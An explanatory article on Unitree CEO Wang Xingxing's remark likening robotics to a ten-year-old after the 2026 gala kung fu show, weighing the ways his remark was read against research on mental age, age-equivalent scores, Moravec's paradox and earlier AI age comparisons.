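# Wang Xingxing's comparison of humanoid robots to a ten-year-old child

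## Unitree, its robots and the 2026 gala

Wang Xingxing is the founder and chief executive of Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, eastern China, that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with two legs, two arms, a torso and usually a head. On February 16, 2026, a troupe of Unitree's humanoids performed kung fu on the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television show. Within days, TechNode (2026) reported, Wang compared the current level of robotics to that of a ten-year-old child. The meaning of the comparison depends on which of a child's abilities one has in mind, and the gala showed only some of them.

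### Wang and his company

Wang comes from the coastal city of Ningbo. *The Robots Cometh*, a *Time* profile (Campbell, 2026), traces his interest in humanoids to age ten, when he saw televised experiments by Marc Raibert, the American roboticist who founded Boston Dynamics. In 2009 Wang went to Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou to study mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics and control. According to *Wang Xingxing*, a short biography in the South China Morning Post, he later worked as an engineer at the drone maker DJI. He founded Unitree in 2016, at 26.

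Unitree began with robot dogs, and they still make up most of the robots it sells. From 2023 to 2025 it sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids, according to the share prospectus that China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) summarizes. In a statement of January 22, 2026, Unitree (2026) said it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to customers in 2025, which is nearly all of the three-year total. Revenue more than quadrupled that year, to 1.70 billion yuan (about $250 million).

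Whether Unitree was the world's largest maker of humanoids in 2025 depends on which shipment figures are used. The research firm Omdia had estimated that Unitree shipped only about 4,200, as Shen (2026) noted in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. An industry report cited in February by Xinhua, the state news agency, put a Chinese rival, AgiBot, first with just over 5,100 and Unitree behind it. Unitree's own figure of more than 5,500 would put it ahead of AgiBot. All of these numbers are small for a manufacturer. On the night of the gala, Wang told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that the company had been promoting humanoids for car factories since 2024 without reaching mass deployment. Cheng's *After this year’s gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, which carries the interview in English, lists the existing markets as consumers,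 research and education, and commercial performances.

Unitree was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application on March 20, and the exchange's listing committee approved it 73 days later, on June 1, which China Daily describes as a record. Trading began on August 19. The shares were offered at 150.8 yuan and closed that day at 845, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). By November 23 the price had fallen to 708 yuan, giving the company a market value of 286 billion yuan, or roughly $40 billion, according to Zhang's *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (2026). Wang made his remark before any of this happened, but he was already leading a company on its way to the stock market and had an obvious interest in how advanced people thought the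 technology was.

### The G1 and the H2

Two models appeared at the gala. The G1, which did most of the performing, is 1.32 meters tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, about the size of a primary-school child. Unitree sells it from $13,500 before tax and shipping. The basic version has 23 powered joints, can hold about two kilograms at the end of an arm, and runs for about two hours on a charge. It has no movable fingers, but a three-fingered hand is an option on the more expensive version for researchers and developers. For the gala, Unitree fitted its robots with newly developed hands that could grip martial arts props.

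The H2 is the size of an adult. Unitree says it is 1.82 meters tall, weighs about 70 kilograms, and has 31 joints, a head with facial features, and arms that can carry about seven kilograms in normal use. The company's online shop lists it at $29,900, the same launch price that Lin's *Unitree’s new H2 brings “streamlined elegance” to humanoid robotics* reported. Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1, starts at 29,900 yuan, or a little over $4,000.

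### The broadcast of February 16

The Spring Festival Gala is a variety show of songs, dances and comedy sketches that the state broadcaster CCTV airs live on the eve of the Lunar New Year. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime* (2026) compares its standing in China to the Super Bowl's in the United States and reports that it drew 79% of the country's live television viewing in 2025. The gala has long showcased national technology, including the space program and drones. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that companies that appear on the gala stage are rewarded with government orders, investors' attention and access to markets.

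The Shenzhen company UBTECH brought 540 small humanoids to the gala in 2016, and Unitree sent a four-legged robot in 2021, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television. Four robot companies took part in 2026, and Unitree's act was the most talked about. MagicLab's robots danced with pop singers, and Noetix's acted in a comedy sketch. Galbot's robot cracked walnuts, picked up broken glass and folded clothes. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes Galbot's performance as a sign that the industry was moving toward practical work.

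The performance was titled *WuBOT*, from *wu*, the Chinese word for "martial". Wang said it used 24 G1s, while Reuters reported only that over a dozen robots took part in the fight sequences. The robots sparred at close quarters with pupils from the Henan Tagou Martial Arts School, with both groups using staffs. The robots also handled swords and nunchucks (two short sticks joined by a chain or cord).

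In quick succession, robots vaulted over a row of tables, did three consecutive backflips on one leg, and ran two steps up a wall before flipping backward off it. Others spun through seven and a half turns in an "airflare", a breakdancing move in which the body circles close to the floor while the legs swing through the air. Unitree's press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) calls nearly all of these world firsts. Xinhua repeated the claim and attributed it to the company, as did Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026).

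The press release describes a flip more than three meters high. Wang told CCTV that the height was two to three meters and that the robots took off from a purpose-built launching platform, according to Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), a newsletter that relays the interview. The platform helped the robots reach that height, but they still had to land the flip themselves.

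Between set pieces, the whole group changed formation at a run, weaving past one another at up to four meters per second. These changes drew less attention than the flips, but Wang kept returning to them in interviews because he expects large groups of working robots to need the same ability. Intense movement makes each robot drift slightly from its mark, and small errors across two dozen robots soon ruin a formation, so every robot had to sense its position and correct it as it moved.

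During a passage of "drunken boxing", a style that imitates a drunkard's stagger, a robot collapsed on its back, apparently by accident, and then sprang to its feet. Reuters saw the sequence as a demonstration of fault recovery, the ability of a robot to get up after a fall. Getting up is a real skill, but the fall was scripted, as both Wang and the director, Chi Yuhan, confirmed. Chi said the idea for the joke came from footage of a robot falling in rehearsal.

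At the close, an H2 came on as a "sword grandmaster", performed a routine with the blade, took a young martial artist by the hands and joined the child in a fist-and-palm salute. The staging made the robot the elder of the pair. An eleven-year-old performer surnamed Fu similarly told CCTV that sparring with the robots was like training with "senior disciples", the martial arts term for older pupils of the same master. Days later, Wang compared the technology to a child of about ten.

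Unitree's act at the 2025 gala was much tamer. Sixteen of its humanoids twirled handkerchiefs alongside human dancers and walked slowly between formations. They moved cautiously and, according to CGTN, needed people to help them off the stage.

A year's progress on that scale is hard to dismiss, and the show was live. But the conditions were very favorable for robots. Geopolitechs lists a flat floor with good grip, steady indoor air, lighting set up in advance, and music that fixes the timing of everything. Liu (2026), writing from Fudan University in Shanghai, grants in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* that the robots had gone from merely being able to move to being stable, but calls the stage a controlled environment and sees an engineering gap still to close. Unitree had also been preparing for this one performance since November.

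### Four kinds of ability

Discussion of the gala, and of Wang's remark after it, leans on a handful of terms that are easy to run together.

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot. To clear a dinner table, for example, it has to see the plates, decide which to lift first and carry them to the sink without breaking them. People in the industry often call the software that does this the robot's "brain", to distinguish it from the motors and joints. On the night of the gala, Wang told 36Kr that no company in the world had clearly overcome the current limits of embodied AI, and that the field had not settled on a single approach.

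Much of the difficulty lies in generalization, which means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Someone who has learned to make coffee at home can usually manage in a friend's kitchen, but robots struggle with such changes. Wang said in the 36Kr interview that engineers can program a robot to work well in one particular environment, but every home is different and nobody can write a separate program for each. At a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he still called adapting to new surroundings and unfamiliar tasks without extra training one of the industry's biggest challenges. He added that breakthroughs during the year had brought a turning point closer, Zhang reported.

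The kung fu routine, by contrast, took place on the stage the robots had been prepared for, so it could show how well they moved but little about how they would cope elsewhere.

Gross motor skill is the control of large body movements such as running, jumping and balancing. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, includes turning a cartwheel and riding a bike among its examples. Fine motor skill is the control of small, precise movements, mainly of the hands. The National Library of Medicine's *Fine motor control* uses picking up a small item between thumb and forefinger as its standard example; buttoning a shirt is a harder, familiar one. The entry also notes that a child's fine motor control helps to establish the child's developmental age. Infants develop gross motor skills before fine ones.

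The robots at the gala mostly showed gross motor skills, such as vaulting, flipping and running. They also used their hands to catch and spin staffs, but a staff is thick, rigid and of known size, so gripping one takes less dexterity than buttoning a shirt.

Cognitive ability covers perceiving, remembering, understanding language, reasoning and planning. A child who hears that grandmother is coming to lunch and sets an extra place without being told is using several of these abilities. The gala gave very little evidence about whether the robots had them. The robots perceived their surroundings well enough to hold a formation, but Wang's team and the show's directors had picked the moves and arranged the storyline. No robot had to understand an instruction from a child or work out what to do next.

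Days after his robots had done backflips off a wall on national television, Wang likened the state of robotics to a ten-year-old child, without specifying in which respect. Few ten-year-olds could do such a backflip, but most can run, climb, button a coat, find the glasses in an unfamiliar kitchen, and follow a request that comes with a reason.

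## What Wang said and how outlets reported it

Wang's comparison reached English readers through short news items that leave out his Chinese words. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, published a paraphrase on February 21, 2026, five days after the gala. *The Level of Development of Humanoid Robots Assessed* (2026), published two days later by the Latvian news site BB.LV, presents the remark as a direct quotation: "Currently, robotics is at the level of a ten-year-old child." Neither outlet mentions where Wang was speaking or what question he was answering.

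### The wording

The two versions match closely. In both, Wang says that the field progresses every year and that widespread use is at least three to five years away, but no more than ten. The overlap suggests that both outlets drew on the same Chinese text, and that Wang did say something close to this. The quotation marks in BB.LV are weak evidence of his exact words, because the site spells his name "Wang Xinxin" and the English sentence has been translated at least once.

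Translation could have changed the subject of Wang's sentence. The Chinese word for robot, 机器人, has no separate plural, and people also use it loosely for the whole field. "Robots are like a ten-year-old" would describe what the machines can do, while "Robotics is at the level of a ten-year-old" sounds more like a remark about how far the industry has come. Both English versions take the second form, and TechNode's is more explicit, referring to the "current level of robotics technology". This is decent evidence that Wang meant the field, though both versions could reflect the wording of whoever wrote the Chinese report.

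Only TechNode includes the obstacles Wang saw to large-scale adoption: the weak generalization of embodied AI, low production yields for core components, and a lack of standardized uses. It also reports that Unitree expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids in 2026 and planned to expand faster into industry and services.

Wang gave the same shipment forecast to 36Kr on the night of the gala. Cheng writes that the interview took place close to midnight, while the show was still on the air, and that Wang had just come back to the base in a Beijing film studio complex where Unitree had trained its robots. Since both outlets reported the forecast, TechNode may have put its short item together from several conversations that week. If so, Wang may not have mentioned the three obstacles in the same answer as the comparison to a child, and they are weaker evidence of what he meant by it.

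The link between the child and the timetable is better supported, since BB.LV quotes Wang making the comparison and, in the next sentence, explaining why people will have to wait. A ten-year-old becomes an adult in eight years, which falls within Wang's limit of ten. That may be chance, but the image of a growing child suits someone who wants to claim fast progress while asking for patience.

### Three readings

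TechNode treats the remark as a judgment on the technology as a whole. BB.LV's interpretation is less clear. Its item opens by saying that humanoid robots are "already comparable in development to human children", which is narrower in subject and more cheerful in tone than the quotation that follows. It then describes the kung fu show as a choreographed display of fluid movement and balance, and quotes Wang immediately afterward. The site never says that he was talking about movement, but readers could easily infer it from this order. The South Korean daily Dong-A Ilbo interprets the remark as a statement about the robots' cognitive ability.

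| Reading | Who holds it | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology as a whole | TechNode | Both English versions have "robotics" as the subject, and Wang goes on to talk about widespread use | A child's age suggests abilities, and an industry has no age in that sense |
| Movement | BB.LV, by its placement of the quotation | Wang spoke within days of the kung fu show | None of the three obstacles is about running, jumping or balance |
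| Cognition | Dong-A Ilbo | Weak generalization is partly a cognitive failing | The other two obstacles have nothing to do with cognition, and neither English version mentions thinking |

The obstacles are the closest thing to an explanation from Wang himself. A production yield is the share of manufactured parts that pass inspection. When the yield is low, the factory has to scrap or repair many parts, so each good one costs more and output is hard to raise. A standardized use is a job that many customers want done in much the same way, so a maker can sell all of them the same robot with the same software. Without such jobs, every sale requires some custom engineering. Both problems would remain even if a robot could reason as well as an adult.

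Generalization, by contrast, takes both cognitive and physical skill. A robot trained on one kettle that has to use another must recognize the new object as a kettle and work out how the lid opens, which are cognitive tasks. It must also grip a handle of a different shape and pour without spilling, which depends on touch and fine motor control. A robot can fail at either stage, and the failure may look the same from the outside.

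Dong-A Ilbo's reading therefore has some basis, and it gained some support the following month. Wang then called the lack of generalization the biggest limitation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chilling to Think They're Catching Up*, and that obstacle is partly cognitive. The claim that the robots think like ten-year-olds still goes considerably further. It depends on tests of language and planning that neither English report mentions.

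Wang's other statements from those weeks suggest that he wasn't referring to movement when he compared humanoid robots to a ten-year-old. CGTN reported that he told China Media Group, the state broadcaster's parent organization, that robots must master physical mobility before anyone can put them to work. On that view, movement is the first stage of a robot's development, and the obstacles in TechNode's list all belong to a later stage. The evidence that he meant movement is almost entirely the timing of his comparison, which came soon after a show that was mostly about physical movement.

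At a forum in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang on March 17, Wang conceded that Unitree's robots could not yet outrun humans, but predicted that within months they would run 100 meters in under ten seconds, Asia Business Daily reported. Very few adults have ever run that fast. Since Wang expected this so soon, he is unlikely to have meant, a month earlier, that his robots ran at the level of a ten-year-old.

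The first reading, that Wang was roughly grading the state of the whole field, fits his words best. He went straight on to discuss when the industry would be ready for widespread use, and people also call an industry "young" or "immature" without meaning that it has the mind of a child. The objection in the table still has some force, since people who compare a machine to a child usually mean its abilities.

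### Other ages for the same robots

A Unitree customer had compared one of the company's robots to a child before Wang did. In February 2025 a man named Lei, who runs a car rental business in Hunan province, posted a video review of a G1 he had bought for 319,000 yuan (about $44,000 at the time) and had hoped to rent out. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bought a 64 Million Won Chinese Humanoid Robot Said to Dance Well*, Lei and his staff found that the robot stood up and began walking within ten seconds of being switched on and could shake hands, but was not agile. Lei thought an ordinary person could learn to operate it in half an hour. He had seen videos of the G1 dancing and concluded that it danced only under remote control. He judged that it could manage only simple movements, at the level of a child of two or three.

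That judgment is only about movement. The headline shortened it to "It's Just Like a 2-Year-Old", which makes it a description of the whole robot. The article is weak in other ways, such as giving the G1's weight as 70 kilograms, twice Unitree's figure, but it shows how easily an age comparison can be separated from the ability it described. Readers can check this headline against the full quotation in the article, but they have no such check for Wang's remark.

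Lei's estimate of two or three years old in February 2025 and Wang's of ten in February 2026 don't show how much Unitree's robots improved in that year. Lei was rating one machine as it came out of the box, without any software of his own. Wang was describing humanoid robots in general, just after a performance that his engineers had spent months preparing. The gap between the two ages partly reflects progress and partly the difference between a customer with a remote control and a team of specialists.

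In July 2026 another comparison to a child appeared, this time without an age. The technology blogger 奥利奥碎片爱科技 attributed it to a CCTV interview in the post *王兴兴：5到10年机器人走进家庭 从“能动”到“能想”的挑战* (2026), which the portal China.com republished on July 27. Wang reportedly called today's humanoids 高学历低能儿, literally "low-ability child with high academic qualifications", a harsh expression for people who do well in school but cannot cope with practical life. He was describing robots that, after extensive training, succeed almost every time in a fixed setting but far less often once the setting changes.

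The exact phrase comes from the blogger's account of the interview, but the argument behind it is better documented. Wang repeated the argument on August 20 in a speech at the World Robot Conference. 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026) report the speech in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, a special page in the trade newspaper China Electronics News. According to their report, Wang said that many AI models worldwide come close to a 100% success rate in fixed settings, given enough data and dedicated training, but that the rate drops very noticeably when the objects or surroundings change. He applied this to the whole field, without exempting his own company.

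Wang's later description, from July, is hard to reconcile with his comparison to a ten-year-old. It describes robots with highly polished skills that don't carry over to new places, whereas an ordinary ten-year-old has modest skills that do. If the July description is the more accurate one, no age fits very well, because children don't go through a stage of doing a job almost perfectly in one room and badly in the next.

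Wang also emphasized different obstacles in the July interview. According to the blogger, he said that the AI in robots was nowhere near good enough, and that neither poor hardware nor high cost was the main problem. He also pointed to a shortage of data, since language models learn from huge amounts of clean text, while data from the physical world is slow and expensive to collect. Component yields, which TechNode listed in February, are not among these obstacles. He may have changed his mind in five months, or he may have been answering a different question, about what robots can do rather than how soon companies can sell them in large numbers. He sounded more optimistic elsewhere in the July interview, reportedly saying that getting robots to do real work needed only "a little more heat", a cooking expression for a dish that is almost ready.

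The least reliable comparison comes from an account on the Chinese portal Sina. On August 8, 2026, it reported that Wang had described Unitree's humanoids as having bodies that surpass an adult's and the brain of a child of five to eight. The article is 新机测评社 (2026), *宇树王兴兴被问360多个问题*, a title that begins "Unitree's Wang Xingxing was asked more than 360 questions". The questions came from an online roadshow, where a company's managers answer investors' questions before a share sale. According to a note at the end of the article, AI wrote it. Without a transcript of the roadshow or a report from an established newspaper, the attribution to Wang is unconfirmed.

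The article's text also gives reasons for doubt. It presents the ages as Wang's own judgment in one place and as a conclusion drawn from his statements and public information in another. Most passages compare the robots' bodies to an adult's, but one compares them to a teenager's. The article puts the brain at five to eight years old and, in the same sentence, the robots' decision-making at preschool level, although Chinese children normally start school at six. It cites numbered references for many of the business figures but none for the ages. It also gives the correct offer price but a company value of about 42 billion yuan, when that price and Unitree's number of shares imply roughly 61 billion.

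The evidence 新机测评社 offers for the two ages does not establish either one. For the superhuman body, the article cites a 25-kilogram machine that can hold up 150 kilograms while standing still, but that machine is the As2-W, which rolls on wheeled legs and is not a humanoid. It also cites keyhole surgery that a G1 performed by remote control, where much of the skill was the operator's. For the childish brain, it cites sales figures in which 73.6% of Unitree's humanoids went to research and education and only 9% to industrial customers. These figures are about who buys the robots. They are consistent with the robots not being ready for factory work, but they don't support an age of five to eight over three or twelve.

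The article also says Wang conceded that Unitree's robots learn skills "like children", through hundreds of millions of simulated attempts, whereas adults can generalize from a few examples. But no child practices anything a hundred million times, and children can also generalize from a few examples. A small child who has seen a handful of dogs can usually recognize the next one.

If Wang did say it, though, the line counts against Dong-A Ilbo's reading of the February remark. If "ten years old" had meant cognitive ability, the robots' mental age would have fallen by two to five years in six months, while Wang was telling audiences that the technology was improving. The two statements are easier to reconcile if "ten" rated the technology as a whole, including both the robots' strong bodies and their weaker minds.

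## What it means to give a machine an age

If Wang's "ten" covered both the robots' strong bodies and their weaker minds, it was a kind of average. Psychologists have expressed children's abilities as ages for more than a century and have learned a good deal about when doing so is misleading.

### Mental age and IQ

The psychologist Alfred Binet joined a commission on pupils with learning difficulties that France's education ministry set up in 1904. In 1905 he and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test. In 1908 they revised the test and grouped its tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the tasks typical of eight-year-olds but none of the harder ones had a mental age of eight, whether the child was six or eleven.

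A mental age is hard to interpret without the child's actual age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing one by the other, and later testers multiplied the result by 100 to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ:

ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has a ratio IQ of 125, and a twelve-year-old with the same mental age has one of 83. The formula fails for adults, whose abilities no longer rise with age. Someone who scored the same at 20 and at 40 would appear to have lost half their IQ. Modern tests therefore compare people with others of their own age. They set the average at 100 and scale the results so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

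Wang gives only the numerator of the fraction. A robot has no actual age to use as the denominator, since one that left the factory a year ago isn't a one-year-old in any useful sense.

### Age-equivalent scores

Schools and clinics still use a form of mental age called the age-equivalent score, the age at which the typical child gets the same test score as the person tested. To find it, a publisher gives the test to a large, representative group and calculates the median score at each age. Riverside Insights' *WJ IV age and grade equivalents vs. standard scores and percentile ranks* gives the example that if the median eleven-year-old gets 600 points, anyone who gets 600 has an age equivalent of eleven. The Woodcock-Johnson IV (WJ IV) also sets 500 points as roughly the performance of an average ten-year-old, so "the level of a ten-year-old" has a definite meaning on its scale.

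Even so, test specialists distrust these scores, and Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using them to diagnose children or decide their school placement.

An age equivalent hides how much children of the same age differ. A guide from BCcampus, which publishes open textbooks in Canada, describes a child of exactly eight whose vocabulary score has an age equivalent of six years and ten months. The score is well within the normal range, although the age equivalent suggests a delay of more than a year. The child scored 8 on a scale where the average is 10 and about two-thirds of children fall between 7 and 13. The spread widens with age. By seventh or eighth grade, according to Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, pupils in the average range can have grade equivalents anywhere from fifth to tenth.

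The steps between years are also unequal, because children learn fastest when they are young. Pearson illustrates this with the third edition of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test. Going from 50 to 55 points raises the age equivalent from four years to four years and four months, while going from 165 to 170 raises it from sixteen years and four months to eighteen years and two months. Pearson therefore warns against adding, subtracting or averaging age equivalents. The warning would apply to Lei's "two or three" and Wang's "ten" even if they had tested the same robot.

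Finally, two people can reach the same score with different skills. In *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores*, the test developer CEM suggests thinking of a child with a reading age of sixteen as a very good reader for their age, not as someone who reads like a typical sixteen-year-old. The problem is worse with machines. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, with 1,547 children aged five to twelve. On the math test, the children did relatively better at addition and the models at fractions, so a child and a model with the same total could have gotten quite different questions right.

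### One number for a child, one for a robot

Despite these faults, a child's age is informative. A child's abilities all depend on the same body, brain, schooling and years of daily life, so the abilities develop roughly together and one predicts the others. Someone who hears that a girl is ten can guess that she can follow a written recipe, ride a bike and carry a glass of water across a room. Some of the guesses may be wrong, but probably not by many years.

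Engineers build a robot's abilities separately, often with different data and software, and progress in one may not improve another. Months of work on a backflip won't help a robot tie a shoelace. The following invented numbers show what happens to an average when abilities improve independently.

| Ability | Invented age level |
|---|---|
| Running | 18 |
| Scripted acrobatics | 14 |
| Tying laces | 5 |
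| Tidying a strange room | 3 |

The mean of the four ages is 10, but none of the robot's abilities is at the level of a ten-year-old. Even the closest, acrobatics, differs by four years. Someone who relied on the mean would expect far too much help around the house and too little speed in a race.

The mean also depends on how much each ability counts. If running gets half the weight and the other three abilities share the rest equally, the robot's age becomes 9 + (14 + 5 + 3) ÷ 6, or about 12.7. If tidying gets half the weight instead, the same robot's age drops to 1.5 + (18 + 14 + 5) ÷ 6, or about 7.7. The list of abilities isn't fixed either. Adding "jumping" at 18 would raise the plain mean to 11.6. Pearson's warning rules out all of these calculations.

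Real AI systems also score unevenly. The models that Tan and colleagues tested did well on vocabulary and math, but all of them were close to chance on mental rotation. That task requires telling a picture of a rotated shape from a picture of its mirror image.

Such a profile is hard to even out on purpose. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to act like children of particular ages and gave them ten browser-based tasks modeled on a standard children's IQ test. Most of the models kept trying to get everything right, and their scores had little to do with the age requested. Giving the agents detailed limits drawn from real children's speech and writing worked better, at least with the stronger models. Even then, language was much easier to adjust than memory, visual reasoning or speed.

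### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is a well-known account of which abilities will advance faster in machines and which will lag. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He estimated that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and moving embody about a billion years of experience, and they work so well that people don't notice how difficult the job is. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are new to it, not because it is especially hard in itself.

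Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the age of a skill can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is very old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. He argues that the pattern surprises people because they judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, and people differ little in the skills that natural selection has acted on most strongly. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, so it seems easy. Erdil describes this account as speculative.

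The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He objects first that nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample tasks of every kind and rate how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They leave out tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both, so the tasks that are hard for people seem to be easy for AI, and vice versa. Narayanan also argues that reasoning was never as easy for computers as Moravec thought. The programs Moravec praised, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, solved problems like stacking blocks in small worlds with complete rules, and failed outside them. The paradox also has a poor record as a forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of a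 hard problem until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012.

The sampling objection is a strong argument against a general law about which tasks are hard for AI. It is weaker against the narrower observation that engineers have struggled for decades to give machines certain skills that toddlers have.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, instead attributes that struggle largely to a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows and few could put it into words. On this view, the gap should close as companies collect recordings of physical work, and there is some evidence that it is closing. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed household challenges such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence's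 robots managed most of them within about three months, though they succeeded in only about half of their attempts. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple robots relying on cameras could do.

Robots that do backflips contradict part of what Moravec wrote, since a one-year-old is only just learning to walk and the robots at the gala ran up a wall. But he was writing about perception as well as mobility, and acrobatics on a prepared stage need rather little perception. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports on a conference where Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild AI, showed a video of one of its robots skipping along a sidewalk. Pathak remarked that the robot wasn't interacting with anything except the ground. By contrast, a person who climbs stairs or picks up a bottle continuously uses vision to correct the movement.

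Backflips may even fit Erdil's version of the paradox. He predicts that machines will master early the skills in which people differ widely, and most people can't do a backflip while gymnasts do them with ease. The fit is loose, because he means gaps between people with the same amount of training. The original complaint still holds for hands. Robots can't match even a toddler's dexterity, according to Penn Engineering's *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025), a project description by the roboticist Michael Posa. The acrobatics narrow Moravec's paradox, since the difficulty now lies mostly in perceiving and handling unfamiliar things, and much less in mobility.

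### Earlier attempts to give AI an age

In AI research, the child was first a plan for building an intelligent machine. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's mind directly. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so programming one might be easy. He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Turing imagined the machine without legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle. He had taught an early child machine a few things, but considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a real success.

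Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used children's ages as targets. Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that by 2005 he was aiming for the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks later extended the list to four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Giving each ability its own age avoids the averaging problem. Brooks attached no tests to the goals because he thought researchers would learn to game the tests. He wanted to judge competence, which becomes clear over long acquaintance and in new situations, rather than a single performance. The six-year-old in his dexterity goal can tie shoelaces, turn on a faucet and eat with chopsticks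 in any setting.

Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave an AI system the verbal part of an IQ test for children aged about four to seven. The system, ConceptNet, was a large database of everyday facts that web users had contributed. The researchers wrote short programs to turn each question into a database query, and a psychologist on the team scored the answers. To look up an IQ, they had to assume an age for the system. ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100, exactly average, if they assumed it was four years old, 88 if five, and 72 if seven.

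ConceptNet's scores varied widely between subtests. Four-year-olds average 10 on each, while ConceptNet scored 13 on defining words and on finding what two things have in common, but only 7 on explaining everyday matters, such as why people shake hands, and on guessing a word from clues. As with the invented robot, the overall result depended on how these abilities were weighted. The test's rules let the examiner choose, within limits, which three subtests count toward verbal IQ. Compared with four-year-olds, ConceptNet was at the 50th percentile on the standard three, the 79th on its best three and the 21st on its worst three.

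ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. One practice question described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male. ConceptNet's top five answers were "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their result did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities, although they had titled their 2013 preliminary reports "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System".

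The best-known Chinese example is Tong Tong, a virtual child that lives in a simulated home. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) unveiled it in 2024 and said it had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old, according to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. Visitors to the exhibition could watch it straighten a crooked picture frame, fetching a stool if the frame was too high, or find a towel to wipe up spilled milk. In March 2025 the institute presented a second version. Yin, Lu and Li (2025), in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*, reported that it performed cognitive tasks like a child of five or six.

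BIGAI made both Tong Tong and the test behind these ages, so the test is more informative about other companies' models. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with eight household tasks, such as packing a suitcase and tidying a desk, that require the skills of a five- or six-year-old. The researchers connected four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-4o, to a virtual body and ran each task 10 to 15 times. The models did best on tasks that relied most on language, such as choosing a gift, and struggled with puzzles and cleaning a room.

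The scores in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* are uneven in the same way. The top-ranked model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.1 out of 100 for selecting gifts, 22.8 for tidying rooms and 3.3 for understanding buttons, and averaged 24.5 over all eight tasks. Newer models have since replaced every model on the list, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. They still show how little an average can reveal, since 24.5 is about a third of the model's best score and about seven times its worst.

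### Why people use ages anyway

An age is appealing mainly because listeners understand it at once. A score of 24.5 on eight household tasks needs a paragraph of explanation, but most listeners have known a ten-year-old. Education researchers use time as a unit for the same reason. The Center for Assessment (2024) collected examples from after the COVID-19 pandemic, including a McKinsey estimate that American pupils in 2022 were 15 to 24 weeks behind in math compared with 2019. It granted that such conversions look reasonable on their face.

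Children's tests are also practical for researchers because publishers try them out on large samples, about 1,700 children for the test given to ConceptNet. Few other tests record so carefully what people can do at an early age. Children's tests also include questions that most children find easy and that an engineer might never think to ask a machine.

Giving a robot an age also implies that it is immature and can be expected to grow, which suited Wang's message of progress and patience. The expectation of growth is the less reliable part of the comparison. A child's weaker abilities usually catch up as it grows up, but a robot that can run as well as an adult and tidy only as well as a toddler won't get better at tidying until somebody works out how to teach it.

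## Movement: how the robots learned kung fu, and how they compare with a child

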